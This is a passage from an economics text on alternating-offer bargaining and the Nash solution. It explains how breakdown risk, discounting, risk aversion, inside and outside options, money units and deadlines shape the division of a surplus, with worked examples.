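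Differences of opinion have the same effect. Each party decides whether to accept an offer using its own estimate of the breakdown rate, lambda_i, so party i's weight is proportional to 1/lambda_i. If party 1 thinks the talks have a 1% chance of collapsing each month and party 2 thinks the chance is 3%, party 1 has a weight of 3/4 and gets $75, even if its estimate is wrong. But each party has to know the other's estimate, because a proposer must know what the other will accept, and neither can treat the other's estimate as evidence. If party 2 lowered its estimate after learning party 1's, the weights would become more equal. A modeller who relies on differing beliefs should be able to explain why they persist.

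### Risk aversion

With von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, a curved utility function represents dislike of risk. Party 1 again gets a third of the $100 if its utility is the square root of its money, party 2's utility equals its money, and a breakdown would leave both with nothing.

The risks each party would accept explain why. At an equal split, party 2 would accept a breakdown risk of almost 2% to get $51 instead of $50, while party 1 would accept just under 1%. Party 2 can therefore hold out for more. When party 1's share is down to $33.33, each would accept a risk of about 1.5% for another dollar, so neither has an advantage. This way of comparing bargainers is older than Nash's theory. In a model that Binmore and colleagues trace to Zeuthen's work of 1930 and to Harsanyi, two parties with incompatible demands compare the risks they can bear, and the one that can bear less gives way.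 This model also leads to the Nash solution. Rasmusen also finds that the more risk-averse party gets less, in a different game where tougher bargaining makes breakdown more likely.

How much less party 1 gets depends on what its utility function covers. If party 1 already has $10,000 and its utility is the square root of its total wealth, it gets $49.97, because its utility is almost linear over a range of $100. A modeller who applies the square root only to party 1's share of the $100 is assuming that party 1 treats the deal as if it had no other wealth.

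Risk aversion can even help a bargainer when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982) examined this case in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose a contractor with $100 of her own is negotiating the price of a job that is worth $110 to the client and will cost her either nothing or $100, with equal chances. If she doesn't mind risk, the price is $80, halfway between her expected cost and the client's value. If her utility is the square root of her wealth, the price is about $82. She would be worse off than if she had refused the job if it turned out to cost $100, so the client has to pay her extra for taking that risk.

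The disagreement point can have the same effect. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a person with square-root utility must allocate an indivisible dollar by lottery, and each gets 16 cents if they fail to agree. The 16 cents give the risk-neutral person 0.16 of the utility of a dollar, but they give the more cautious person 0.4. The more cautious person therefore has the better fallback and wins the dollar with probability 0.62 in the Nash solution. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) observes that all the standard bargaining solutions favour the more risk-averse person when two people bargain over an indivisible dollar.

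The same paper shows how much this depends on the parties knowing each other's attitudes. Suppose those attitudes are private, but both people are known to prefer a coin toss to disagreement. Any procedure that treats them alike and never wastes a possible gain must use the coin toss, however cautious either of them is. More generally, the paper finds that when the frontier is straight, no fully efficient procedure can make the parties' expected utilities depend on private disagreement payoffs. A modeller who expects the division to shift with the disagreement point is therefore assuming that each side knows the other's disagreement payoff.

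In the time model with equal discount rates, party 1 gets the same third because it would give up more money to avoid a delay. No one in that game chooses between a sure thing and a lottery, so the outcome would not change if party 1's attitude to lotteries changed but its choices between sums and dates stayed the same. Someone who insures everything but borrows and lends at the market rate would get half in the time model and less than half in the breakdown model. Estimates of risk aversion from insurance or portfolio choices are therefore useful for choosing the utilities only in the breakdown model.

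### When delay is costly and the talks may collapse

Most real negotiations involve both motives. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues combine them by assuming von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that also shrink over time. An agreement at time t is worth u_i exp(-r_i t) to party i, and a breakdown at time t is worth b_i exp(-r_i t). If the talks never end, both parties get zero.

Suppose party i refuses an offer and expects v_i from its own proposal a short time tau later. Delay costs it about r_i tau v_i. With probability lambda tau the talks break down in the meantime, and it gets b_i instead of v_i. Refusing is therefore worth about

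v_i - r_i tau v_i - lambda tau (v_i - b_i).

Collecting the terms in v_i turns this into

v_i - (lambda + r_i) tau (v_i - q_i), where q_i = lambda b_i / (lambda + r_i).

A refusal thus reduces party i's gain over q_i by the fraction (lambda + r_i) tau, whereas in the time model it reduced the gain over zero by the fraction r_i tau. The rest of the argument is the same, so the disagreement point is (q1, q2) and each party's weight is proportional to 1/(lambda + r_i).

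The payoff q_i is what party i would get by refusing every offer until the talks collapsed. It is smaller than b_i because the talks may take a long time to collapse. The survey gives a general rule that the disagreement point should be the payoffs the parties would get if both kept refusing.

For example, let the parties divide a sum of 1, with utility equal to money. The breakdown rate is 0.10 a year, the discount rates are 0.05 and 0.10, and the breakdown payoffs are 0.2 and 0.1. Then

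q1 = 0.10 × 0.2 / 0.15 = 0.133 and q2 = 0.10 × 0.1 / 0.20 = 0.05.

The weights are in the ratio 1/0.15 to 1/0.20, which gives 0.571 and 0.429. After subtracting the disagreement payoffs, 0.817 remains to be divided. Party 1 gets 0.133 + 0.571 × 0.817 = 0.60 and party 2 gets 0.40. In the game itself, with monthly offers, party 1 gets 0.603 if it proposes first and 0.597 if party 2 does.

The next table varies the breakdown rate and keeps everything else the same.

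| Breakdown rate per year | Disagreement point | Party 1's weight | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 / 0.333 |
| 0.01 | (0.033, 0.009) | 0.647 | 0.653 / 0.347 |
| 0.10 | (0.133, 0.050) | 0.571 | 0.600 / 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.190, 0.091) | 0.512 | 0.558 / 0.442 |
| Very large | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.550 / 0.450 |

When the breakdown rate is small compared with the discount rates, the time model is a good approximation. The breakdown payoffs barely affect the split, and party 1 gets about two thirds because it is twice as patient. When the breakdown rate is large, bargaining would probably break down before discounting mattered much, so the disagreement point approaches the breakdown payoffs and the weights become nearly equal, as in the breakdown model. Even then, the risk in any one round is small, because the limit shortens the rounds while keeping the yearly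 rate fixed.

Even a small risk of breakdown makes the weights nearly equal, as they are near the bottom of the table. A 1% chance each week that the talks collapse amounts to a rate of about 0.52 a year, which is five times the higher of the two discount rates and lowers party 1's weight to 0.52. Differences in borrowing costs are therefore a poor justification for very unequal weights in a business deal that could plausibly fall through within a year or two.

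One shortcut is to use the breakdown payoffs as the disagreement point and keep the weights from the mixed formula. It gives the right answer in this example only because r1 b1 equals r2 b2. With breakdown payoffs of 0.4 and 0, party 1's correct share is 0.686, but the shortcut gives 0.743.

### Payoffs while the dispute lasts

A party may also receive payoffs while it is still negotiating, which Muthoo calls inside options. Aruna lives in her house until she sells it, and striking workers may draw strike pay. Muthoo also gives the example of a married couple who argue about the housework. Their impasse payoffs come from staying married without cooperating, whereas divorce would be an outside option.

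If party i receives c_i per year during the dispute, the same steps as before give

q_i = (c_i + lambda b_i) / (lambda + r_i),

and the weights do not change. With no risk of breakdown, q_i is c_i/r_i, the value of receiving c_i for ever. In the numerical example, an income of 0.015 a year for party 1 during the dispute would raise q1 from 0.133 to 0.233 and its share from 0.60 to 0.643.

When the parties are bargaining over a wage or another regular payment, it is easier to compare the payments directly. The 1989 survey recommends setting the disagreement point at what each side receives per period during the strike. Suppose a worker produces $1,000 a week, strike pay is $200, the firm earns nothing during a strike, and both sides discount at the same rate. The wage is $200 plus half of the remaining $800, or $600. If the firm had stockpiled enough goods to keep earning $300 a week per worker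 during the strike, the wage would be $200 plus half of the remaining $500, or $450. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher had the Coal Board build up a year's worth of coal before its confrontation with the miners' union.

If the talks can also break down, the disagreement payment per week is a weighted average of the dispute payment and the payment after a breakdown. The weights are proportional to the discount rate r_i and the breakdown rate lambda, respectively. At a discount rate of 5% and a breakdown rate of 10%, strike pay gets one third of the weight. If the worker could expect $350 a week after a breakdown, the disagreement payment would be $300.

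In a Nash product, a union's strike fund belongs in the disagreement point. Muthoo describes the fund as a source of bargaining power, which is reasonable in ordinary language, but increasing the union's weight as well would count the fund twice.

Strike funds also run out. Barth (1991), in *Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining*, studies an alternating-offer game in which the union receives strike pay for a limited time T and nothing afterwards. If the workers' other job prospects are poor, the disagreement payment is the strike pay multiplied by 1 - exp(-rT). For a fund that lasts one year and a discount rate r of 5%, this factor is 0.049. The $200 a week then counts as $9.75, and the wage is about $505 instead of $600. The reduction is large because the alternative to agreement in the model is a dispute that could last forever, and the fund covers only the first year. Using the full $200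 assumes that the union could pay it for as long as a strike might last. Barth finds that if the workers' job prospects are somewhat better, the disagreement payment becomes a weighted average of strike pay and the wage available elsewhere, with more weight on strike pay the longer the union can hold out.

The dispute must also reduce the two sides' combined income. If strike pay exceeded the firm's and workers' combined losses from striking, Barth's game would begin with a strike, because the two sides would earn more in total that way. He considers this unrealistic because the union's supporters would have to pay out more than the strike cost both sides.

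These formulas take the payoffs during a dispute as given, though the parties can often influence them, for example by choosing between a full strike and a ban on overtime. In Nash's 1953 theory, each party first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Binmore and colleagues stress that this makes sense only if the threats are binding. If the parties cannot bind themselves, the disagreement point should reflect what they would actually do during a dispute, even if they threaten something worse.

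### Matching the inputs to the situation

In the table, c_i is party i's yearly income during the dispute (zero if it has none), b_i is its breakdown payoff, and weights are proportional to the expression shown.

| Reason to settle | Utilities | Disagreement payoff | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is costly | Time preference, with discount rate r_i | c_i / r_i | 1/r_i |
| The talks may break down, at a rate both parties agree on | Von Neumann-Morgenstern | b_i | Equal |
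| The talks may break down, and the risk party i attaches to its own refusals is lambda_i | Von Neumann-Morgenstern | b_i | 1/lambda_i |
| Delay is costly and the talks may break down | Von Neumann-Morgenstern, discounted at r_i | (c_i + lambda b_i) / (lambda + r_i) | 1/(lambda + r_i) |

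## Treating outside options

A party's outside option is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good. In the house sale, Aruna would sell for £50,000 or more and Mohan would pay up to £70,000. Suppose a second buyer will pay Aruna £56,000 at any time. Economists often use an outside option like this as the disagreement payoff. Aruna then starts with a profit of £6,000, she and Mohan split the other £14,000 equally, and the price is £63,000. In the alternating-offer game with equal discount rates, however, the price is £60,000, the same as without the second buyer. If the second buyer would pay £64,000, using the outside option as the disagreement payoff gives a price of £67,000, while the game gives £64,000.

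Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call the common practice naive. In their survey of the same year, Binmore and colleagues note that it is commonplace in models of wage negotiations. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* calls this rule "split-the-difference" and the one that comes from the game "deal-me-out". Under deal-me-out, an option has an effect only if its holder would get more from it than from continuing to bargain, in which case the holder gets exactly the option's value.

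### Deriving the result

Suppose two parties with a common discount factor delta divide a sum of 1. After refusing an offer from party 1, party 2 can either leave and get b, in which case party 1 gets nothing, or wait a round and make its own proposal. Party 1 has no outside option.

As before, x is party 1's share under its own proposal and y its share under party 2's. Party 2 now has two alternatives to accepting an offer, and it will use the better one, so the indifference equations become

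1 - x = max(b, delta (1 - y))

y = delta x.

If waiting is better than leaving, the original equations still hold and party 2 gets delta/(1 + delta). Leaving is better when b is greater than delta/(1 + delta), which is 0.474 for a discount factor of 0.9, and party 2 then gets b.

If party 2's outside option is worth 0.3, party 2 would not take it, because refusing and waiting is worth 0.474 today. Party 1 knows this and can ignore a threat to leave. If the option is worth 0.6, party 1 must offer 0.6 but need not offer more, because party 2 cannot do better by refusing. If party 2 waited, it would have to offer 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to party 1 and could keep 0.64, which is worth only 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 today.

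Shaked and Sutton's bounding argument for the original game also shows that there is no other equilibrium outcome. Let M1 and m1 be party 1's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs when it proposes, and define M2 and m2 in the same way for party 2.

1. Party 2 accepts any offer above both b and delta M2, so m1 ≥ 1 - max(b, delta M2). When party 2 proposes, it must leave party 1 at least delta m1, so M2 ≤ 1 - delta m1. Together these give m1 ≥ 1 - max(b, delta(1 - delta m1)).
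2. Party 2 never settles for less than b or delta m2, so M1 ≤ 1 - max(b, delta m2). Party 1 accepts any offer above delta M1, so m2 ≥ 1 - delta M1. Together these give M1 ≤ 1 - max(b, delta(1 - delta M1)).
3. The bound on M1 means that M1 is at most 1 - b and also at most 1/(1 + delta). The bound on m1 means that m1 is at least one of these two numbers, so it is at least the smaller of them.

Party 1's highest and lowest payoffs therefore both equal the smaller of 1 - b and 1/(1 + delta). Osborne and Rubinstein state the same result and add that the parties agree at once, so party 2 never leaves.

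In the original result by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, both parties can have outside options, e1 and e2. Binmore and colleagues report in their survey that the equilibrium is unique if e1 + e2 is less than 2 delta/(1 + delta). As delta approaches 1, this condition requires only that an agreement be worth more than the two options together. When the condition holds, at most one option can exceed delta/(1 + delta). If party 1 proposes first, it gets 1 - e2 when party 2's option exceeds that level, and 1 - delta(1 - e1) when its own does. With delta = 0.9, for example, an option of 0.6 gives party 1 0.64, because party 2 would have to wait a round to make its own offer of 0.6. The extra 0.04 disappears as rounds get shorter.

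### Comparing the two rules

The table gives party 2's share of a sum of 1 in the limit, when party 1 has no outside option and the parties are equally patient.

| Party 2's outside option | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The rules differ most when party 2's outside option is one half, where split-the-difference gives party 2 a quarter of the sum more than the game does. Under split-the-difference, raising the option by 0.1 always raises party 2's share by 0.05. In the game, the same increase has no effect below one half and raises the share by the full 0.1 above one half. A model that wrongly uses split-the-difference can therefore overstate party 2's share while understating how much a better option would raise it.

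Both parties may have outside options. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, gives the example of a graduate and an employer who can produce $1 together. The graduate could earn w elsewhere, and the employer could hire an equally good graduate at a higher wage, w'. The game gives a wage of 50 cents unless w is above 50 cents, in which case the wage is w, or w' is below 50 cents, in which case the wage is w'. If w is 30 cents and w' is 90 cents, the wage is 50 cents, while the common practice of splitting the difference between w and w' gives 60 cents. If w is 10 cents and w' is 40 cents, the wage is 40 cents, while splitting the difference gives only 25 cents, which exaggerates the advantage the employer gets from its stronger outside option.

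To apply the game's rule in an economic model, one maximises the Nash product over the agreements that give each party at least its outside option. The disagreement point still comes from the payoffs during an impasse and after a breakdown. In the earlier example with both discounting and a breakdown risk, party 2 got 0.40. An outside option of 0.35 for party 2 would leave that share unchanged, while one of 0.45 would raise it to 0.45.

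The same rule applies with unequal weights, but the weights change how large an option must be to affect the split. If party 1 is twice as patient as party 2 and there is no breakdown risk, party 2 gets one third without an option, so an option worth 0.4 raises its share to 0.4. Splitting the difference with the same weights would give it 0.4 plus a third of the remaining 0.6, for a total of 0.6.

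Split-the-difference is correct when an outside event forces the parties to take their alternatives, because party 2 may then end up with 0.3 even though it would rather keep bargaining. It is also correct in Nash's demand game if both parties must take their outside options when their demands are incompatible, since neither can change its demand.

### When a party can leave

The result depends on party 2 being able to leave only after it has refused an offer, which always gives party 1 a last chance to keep party 2 from leaving. In their survey, Binmore and colleagues think this captures traditional face-to-face bargaining. Shaked studied a different arrangement in 1987, and his later article on the subject contrasts bazaars with "hi tech" markets. He had in mind markets in which people make binding deals quickly by telephone. A party whose offer is refused can hang up before hearing a counteroffer,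 so it can in effect make a final offer.

Shaked found equilibria in which party 1 believes party 2's threat to leave and others in which it does not. Suppose delta is 0.9, party 2's outside option is worth 0.6, and party 2 can leave immediately after party 1 refuses its offer. If party 1 is sure that party 2 would leave, party 1 will accept almost nothing, so party 2 can demand the whole sum.

Party 2's willingness to leave depends on what it expects party 1 to offer next if it stays. If it expects 0.667, staying is worth 0.6 today, so its threat to leave is credible. If it expects a better offer, it would stay, and party 1 can safely refuse an extreme demand. The parties' expectations can also depend on what has happened so far. For example, if party 1 has just offered less than 0.667, they may expect party 2 to get the whole sum next round, which discourages party 1 from making such a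 low offer.

When party 1 proposes first, party 2 can therefore get anything from 0.667 to 0.9 in equilibrium. In the limit, the range runs from 0.6 to the whole sum. Osborne and Rubinstein find multiple equilibria whether party 2 can leave only after party 1 refuses an offer or after any refusal. In both cases, a small enough outside option has no effect.

*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* reaches a similar result for a worker who brings a better outside offer to the current employer and can leave after any refusal. If both sides are patient enough, every wage between the outside offer and the entire net surplus can be an equilibrium. The worker may also leave in equilibrium, which never happens when only a responder can opt out.

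A modeller therefore has to check whether the other side can respond before a party walks away. If it cannot, a party with a good outside option still gets at least that option's value, but the game alone does not determine how much more. The survey also mentions that Harsanyi and Selten (1988) reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options. Their model is not strictly comparable, but the survey describes the disagreement as worrying and calls for more work on different bargaining procedures.

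### Experiments on leaving

The two rules' predictions differ enough to test in a laboratory. In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, deal-me-out performed well compared with split-the-difference, which is evidence against routinely using outside options as the disagreement point.

It is weaker evidence that people reason as the game assumes. Bargainers who split money equally, unless one of them could do better by leaving, would reach the same divisions as equally patient players in the limit. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by giving the parties different discount factors. If party 1 were twice as patient and party 2's outside option were 0.3, party 2 would get a third in the game but half under an equal-split habit.

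Another test keeps the payoffs the same and changes how the talks end. In *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) compared forced breakdown with voluntary exit. If both parties are risk-neutral and party 2's alternative is worth 0.3, theory predicts that party 2 gets about 0.65 when chance can impose the alternative and 0.5 when party 2 has to choose it. A rule of thumb based only on the size of the alternative would predict the same division in both cases.

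Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested whether it matters who can opt out. In his "bazaar" only the responder could opt out, while in the "high-tech market" the proposer could also opt out after a refusal. In theory, the responder's threat to delay agreement has almost no force in the high-tech market, so the first proposer should get significantly more there than in the bazaar.

Sloof's results confirmed these predictions once he allowed for a significant fraction of subjects who disliked unequal outcomes. The results support modeling the timing of exit, but they don't support assuming that everyone cares only about their own money. Someone who dislikes inequality may refuse a very unequal offer even if the proposer's threat to leave is credible, so an applied model that assumes selfish parties could exaggerate the power of a final offer.

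### Who should own the yacht

The choice between the two rules can reverse an economic conclusion. In Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's property rights theory of the firm, ownership matters because contracts cannot specify every useful investment. Managers invest first and bargain over the revenue later. Owning an asset raises what a manager can earn without the other manager, which affects both the bargain and the earlier decision to invest. The theory uses split-the-difference and implies that owning an asset encourages a manager to invest.

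*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Hart and Moore. A chef and a skipper can offer a luxury cruise together and earn 80. If the skipper first spends 11 of his own money researching a better route, the cruise earns 100. The investment is worth making because it adds 20 to revenue, which is more than it costs.

If the skipper owns the yacht, he could earn 50 alone, or 60 if he has invested, and the chef could earn 20 elsewhere. If the chef owns it, she could earn 50 without him and he could earn 20 elsewhere, whether or not he has invested. The table shows what the skipper gets from the later bargain, before subtracting the cost of 11.

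| Bargaining rule | Owner | Skipper gets if he does not invest | Skipper gets if he invests | Gain from investing | Does he invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference | Skipper | 55 | 70 | 15 | Yes |
| Split-the-difference | Chef | 25 | 35 | 10 | No |
| Deal-me-out | Skipper | 50 | 60 | 10 | No |
| Deal-me-out | Chef | 30 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

Under split-the-difference, the skipper should own the yacht, because he invests only if he owns it. Under deal-me-out, the chef should own it. If the skipper is the owner, he could earn more than half of the joint revenue by leaving, so he gets just the value of his outside option, which the investment raises by only 10. If the chef is the owner, she gets 50 whether or not he invests, and the skipper gets the rest, including the whole 20 that his investment adds.

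Neither rule is right for every pair of managers. De Meza and Lockwood (1998) show in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* that the original theory's results hold if managers can do other work while they negotiate. Their separate earnings are then impasse payoffs and belong in the disagreement point. If taking the best alternative job ends the negotiation, those earnings are outside options, and the results can be very different. In the example, the choice of rule depends on whether the skipper can run his own cruises while he and the chef are still arguing, or whether sailing without her would end the partnership.

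Other conclusions about the boundaries of firms can change too. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* finds that independent assets should sometimes have a common owner, and that strictly complementary assets should sometimes have separate owners. An economist who assumed split-the-difference would miss these cases.

Under fairly weak assumptions, however, the outside-option rule implies that ownership almost always discourages investment. The 1999 paper finds this unrealistic, because an investment often stays with the asset after the person who made it leaves. Suppose the skipper also alters the yacht's keel so that it can enter more ports. This raises his total cost to 16 and adds 10 to what the yacht's owner could earn alone. If the chef owns the yacht, her outside option rises from 50 to 60, and the skipper's gain from investing falls from 20 to 10, so he does not invest.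 If he owns it, his outside option rises from 50 to 70, so he gains 20 and invests.

The skipper is therefore again the best owner, even under deal-me-out. In de Meza and Lockwood (2004), *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm*, such spillovers again let the theory use the outside-option rule without implying that ownership discourages investment. An analyst needs to know both whether leaving ends the talks and how much of a manager's investment would stay with the asset.

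### Options that depend on other negotiations

So far, the value of an outside option has been a fixed number, but it is often the result of another negotiation. In the earlier example, a seller has two possible buyers, one who values the good at 10 and another who values it at 6. Trading with the second buyer is worth 6 to the seller only if that buyer would pay the full 6.

Abreu and Manea (2025) model this case in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*. In each round, the seller chooses one of the two buyers to bargain with, and a fair coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. If the other refuses, the seller chooses again in the next round. The seller and both buyers have the same discount factor.

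In equilibria where past refusals do not affect anyone's behaviour, the price approaches the larger of half the higher buyer's value and all of the lower buyer's value as rounds get shorter. Here that is 6. If the second buyer valued the good at only 3, the price would approach 5 and the seller would always trade with the first buyer.

The option to trade with the second buyer affects the outcome only if that buyer has some chance of trading. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller approaches the second buyer about 0.5% of the time and has an expected payoff of 5.94. If the seller never did so, the first buyer would pay only about 5, and the seller would then want to switch to the second buyer, who would pay almost 6. Occasional trade with the second buyer wastes some of the possible gain, but the waste disappears in the limit. *Decentralized bargaining* finds the same connection in larger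 matching markets, where options created by other possible matches can limit equilibrium payoffs only if there is some mismatch.

Abreu and Manea show that if behaviour can depend on past refusals, the seller can get any price from 5 to 10 in the limit. Prices are low when a seller who fails to agree with one buyer almost always returns to that buyer in the next round, so the buyers barely compete. Prices are high when the first buyer expects a refusal to lead to a series of unsuccessful talks between the seller and the second buyer. To avoid this delay, the first buyer accepts a price well above 6. The seller is willing to delay because returning to the first buyer too early would lead to a lower price.

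If the seller meets a randomly chosen buyer in each round, instead of choosing which buyer to meet, the range changes but the problem remains. The seller's payoff in the limit is then at least 5.5, and Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium in which it is 5.82, still below the 6 that the second buyer would pay. Payoffs up to 10 also remain possible. But if the second buyer valued the good at 3, random matching would give a price of 5 in every equilibrium, whereas letting the seller choose would still allow any price from 5 to 10.

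Abreu and Manea add two conditions that restore the price of 6 in the model where the seller chooses which buyer to approach. A failed negotiation with the first buyer must not greatly increase that buyer's chance of trading relative to the other's, and the seller must not approach a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. These conditions allow some dependence on the past, so they are less restrictive than assuming that refusals never affect behaviour. A modeller can also look for evidence about them in a real market, such as how often sellers return to buyers who have just turned them down.

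In a market with many kinds of partner, outside options can be circular. Talamàs imagines business graduates who ask one group of firms for a high wage because a second group would pay it, although the second group would pay it only because the first would. This circularity does not arise in stationary equilibrium in his model. Each person gets the most that a Nash bargain would give them in any partnership, if their own outside option is ignored but the partner gets at least what the partner could get elsewhere.

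In one of his examples, a chef can start a restaurant worth 100 with a maître d'hôtel or 80 with an ordinary manager. A cook can start one worth 60 with a maître d'hôtel or 50 with a manager. New people of each type keep arriving, so nobody runs out of possible partners. Chefs and maîtres d'hôtel split their 100 equally. A manager working with a chef must leave the chef the 50 he could get with a maître d'hôtel, so the manager gets 30 of the 80. A cook must then leave a manager 30 of their 50 and gets 20.

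The effects of a change therefore run in only one direction. If the partnership of a chef and a maître were worth 104, each would get 52. Managers would then get 28, because they would have to pay chefs more, and cooks would get 22. If the partnership of a cook and a manager were worth 52 instead of 50, cooks would get the extra 2 and nobody else's payoff would change.

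## Checking the conditions: cases in which the limit result fails

The rules for weights, disagreement points and outside options all rely on assumptions about how the parties bargain. Changing some seemingly minor assumptions, such as whether the parties can divide a cent, can give one party the whole sum or leave the game with no single prediction.

### A fixed cost for every round

Discounting reduces what a party expects to get by a percentage, so the party with the larger share loses more money by waiting, other things equal. Some bargaining costs are fixed instead. A lawyer who charges $1,000 for each exchange of drafts costs the same whether the client expects to win $10,000 or $90,000. Rubinstein's 1982 article also solves the game for parties who pay a fixed cost per round and do not discount.

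Suppose the parties are dividing $100, and each round of delay costs party 1 $1 and party 2 $2. Let x be what party 1 gets under its own proposal and y what it gets under party 2's. For party 1 to be indifferent between accepting and refusing party 2's proposal, x must be $1 more than y, but for party 2 to be indifferent about party 1's proposal, x must be $2 more than y. Both can't be true, so one party gets nothing when the other proposes. Party 1 asks for the whole $100, and party 2 accepts because refusing would cost it $2 and gain it only $1, since it would have to offer party 1 $99 in the next round. If party 2 proposes first, party 1 gets $99.

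Shorter rounds don't help. If the costs were one cent and two cents, party 1 would still take everything when it proposed first.

If the costs are equal, the indifference equations require only that x exceed y by that cost, so they have many solutions. With a cost of $10 each, the first proposer can get anything from $10 to $100 in equilibrium. The parties may also agree late. For example, party 1 could open by asking for everything, party 2 could refuse, and the two could split the $100 equally in the next round, leaving each with $40 after costs. Party 1 doesn't open with a more reasonable offer because both expect that party 2 would then get the whole sum in the next round. Party 2 would therefore refuse anything below $90.

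In most applications the parties also discount, so the modeller can treat regular bargaining costs as negative income during the dispute. Suppose two parties dividing $100 pay legal fees of $1 and $2 a year, and both discount at 5%. Paying these fees for ever would cost them $20 and $40 in present value, so the disagreement point is (-20, -40) and the Nash solution gives party 1 $60. A year's delay costs each of them about $4 in interest and fees. With a discount rate of 1%, the same fees would give party 1 the whole $100. One party therefore takes everything only when the difference in fees is large compared with the interest on the $100.

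The limit result requires any fees to depend on time. If the parties instead pay for each exchange of offers, shortening the rounds raises their yearly costs without limit, so the modeller should solve the game with a realistic delay between offers.

### A smallest unit of money

Rubinstein's proof assumes that a party can raise its demand by any amount, however small. Real offers are in whole cents or larger steps. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit*, showed that when offers are restricted in this way, any division can be an equilibrium if the rounds are short enough.

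For example, suppose the parties are dividing a dollar with a discount factor of 0.995, and both expect party 1 to get 30 cents in every round. If they could divide the dollar as finely as they liked, party 1 could ask for 30.2 cents. Party 2 would accept the other 69.8, because 70 cents in the next round is worth only 69.65 now. With whole cents, party 1 has to ask for at least 31 to get more than 30, and party 2 does better to refuse the remaining 69. Party 1 therefore can't improve on 30 cents. The same reasoning applies to every other division when the discount factor is above 0.99, because a round's delay then reduces the value of even the whole dollar by less than a cent.

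Agreement may also come late. The parties can plan to agree on any division in, say, the twentieth round, because each expects to get nothing if it departs from the plan.

The table gives the largest sum for which van Damme and colleagues' argument covers every division. It assumes that the parties value money in proportion to the amount, discount at 10% a year and bargain in whole cents.

| Time between offers | Largest sum |
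|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 |
| One hour | $876 |
| One minute | About $52,600 |
| One second | About $3.2 million |

For larger sums, the proposer's best and worst equilibrium payoffs differ by less than the amount in the table. If two people bargain over a gain of $50,000 in whole cents, with a day between offers, those payoffs therefore differ by less than $36.50. But people who negotiate over houses or companies seldom haggle over cents. If they make offers in steps of $1,000, the one-day figure rises to $3.65 million, and the game doesn't restrict the division of the $50,000 at all.

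Van Damme and colleagues call Rubinstein's model an "imbalanced idealization" because it includes the effect of a minute's interest but leaves out the smallest unit of money, such as a cent. They don't suggest that negotiators really care about either, but they think a model should include both or neither. They also show that if the unit shrinks while the delay between offers stays the same, all equilibrium payoffs converge to Rubinstein's. The result therefore depends on whether the unit or the delay becomes negligible first.

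A modeller can check this by dividing the smallest step between possible offers by the fraction of a payoff lost in one round. If the result is small compared with the sum being divided, the Nash solution is a good approximation. If it is large, a modeller who still assumes an equal split needs some other reason for it, such as a convention. A risk of breakdown lowers the result. If the talks also had a 1% chance each week of collapsing and leaving both parties with nothing, the one-day figure in the table would fall from $36.50 to about $6.

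The smallest unit also changes the effect of a deadline. In the original game, the advantage of making the last proposal fades as the deadline gets later. If offers must be in whole cents and the discount factor is 0.995, the party who makes the last proposal gets at least 98.5 cents of the dollar, even if the deadline is a thousand rounds away.

### A deadline

Even if money is perfectly divisible, the Nash result requires a deadline that is far away in time, not just many rounds away. Imai and Salonen (2012), in *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems*, fix the date of the deadline and let the time between offers go to zero. A fair coin picks the proposer in each round, both parties discount at the same rate, and each gets a known payoff if they miss the deadline. The limit lies between the Nash solution and one proposed by Howard Raiffa.

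The Raiffa solution starts from what the parties would get without an agreement. It averages two outcomes, each the best for one party that leaves the other no worse off than at the starting point. The average becomes the new starting point, and repeating the step leads to a point on the frontier.

Backward reasoning from a deadline works the same way. In the last round, the proposer offers the other party its payoff from missing the deadline and keeps the rest. Before a coin toss picks the proposer, each party expects the average of its two possible outcomes. If the parties don't discount, each can expect this average from refusing an offer one round earlier, so the average is the starting point for that round. In *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1991), Tomas Sjöström showed that the equilibrium approaches the Raiffa solution when rounds are short and the parties discount little before the deadline.

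In the earlier example, party 1's utility is the square root of its share and party 2's utility equals its share. Starting from (0, 0), the averages are (0.5, 0.5), then (0.604, 0.625), then (0.608, 0.630), where they settle. A utility of 0.608 means party 1 gets 37% of the money, compared with 33.3% in the Nash solution.

With discounting, the outcome moves from the Raiffa solution towards the Nash solution as the time to the deadline grows. The table shows what party 1 gets of $100 when both parties discount at 5% a year and rounds are very short. In the first case, utility equals money, and after the deadline party 1 would get $40 and party 2 nothing. The second case is the square-root example, in which neither party would get anything after the deadline. In the third case, utility equals money, the parties alternate, party 1 makes the last proposal, and again neither would get anything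 after the deadline.

| Time to deadline | Party 1 has $40 to fall back on | Party 1 has square-root utility | Party 1 proposes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $70.00 | $36.96 | $100.00 |
| 1 year | $69.02 | $36.70 | $97.56 |
| 10 years | $62.13 | $35.05 | $80.33 |
| 50 years | $51.64 | $33.42 | $54.10 |
| No deadline | $50.00 | $33.33 | $50.00 |

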